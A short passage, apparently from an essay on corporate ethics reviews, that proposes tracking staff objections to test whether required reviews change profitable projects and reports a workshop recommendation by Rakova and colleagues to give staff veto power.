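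A company could help settle the question by recording each objection that staff raise, whether a required review prompted it, what the project was expected to earn and what management did next. If objections raised in reviews changed profitable projects no more often than those raised informally, the cynics would have a strong case. For now, the cynics seem mostly right about which projects go ahead, because the people who decide are usually responsible for the budget. Defenders better explain why some objections are raised early enough to change a design. Rakova and colleagues discussed their early findings at a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society. One recommendation from the workshop was to give staff at several levels of an organisation the power to veto a project, which would make their objections much harder to ignore.
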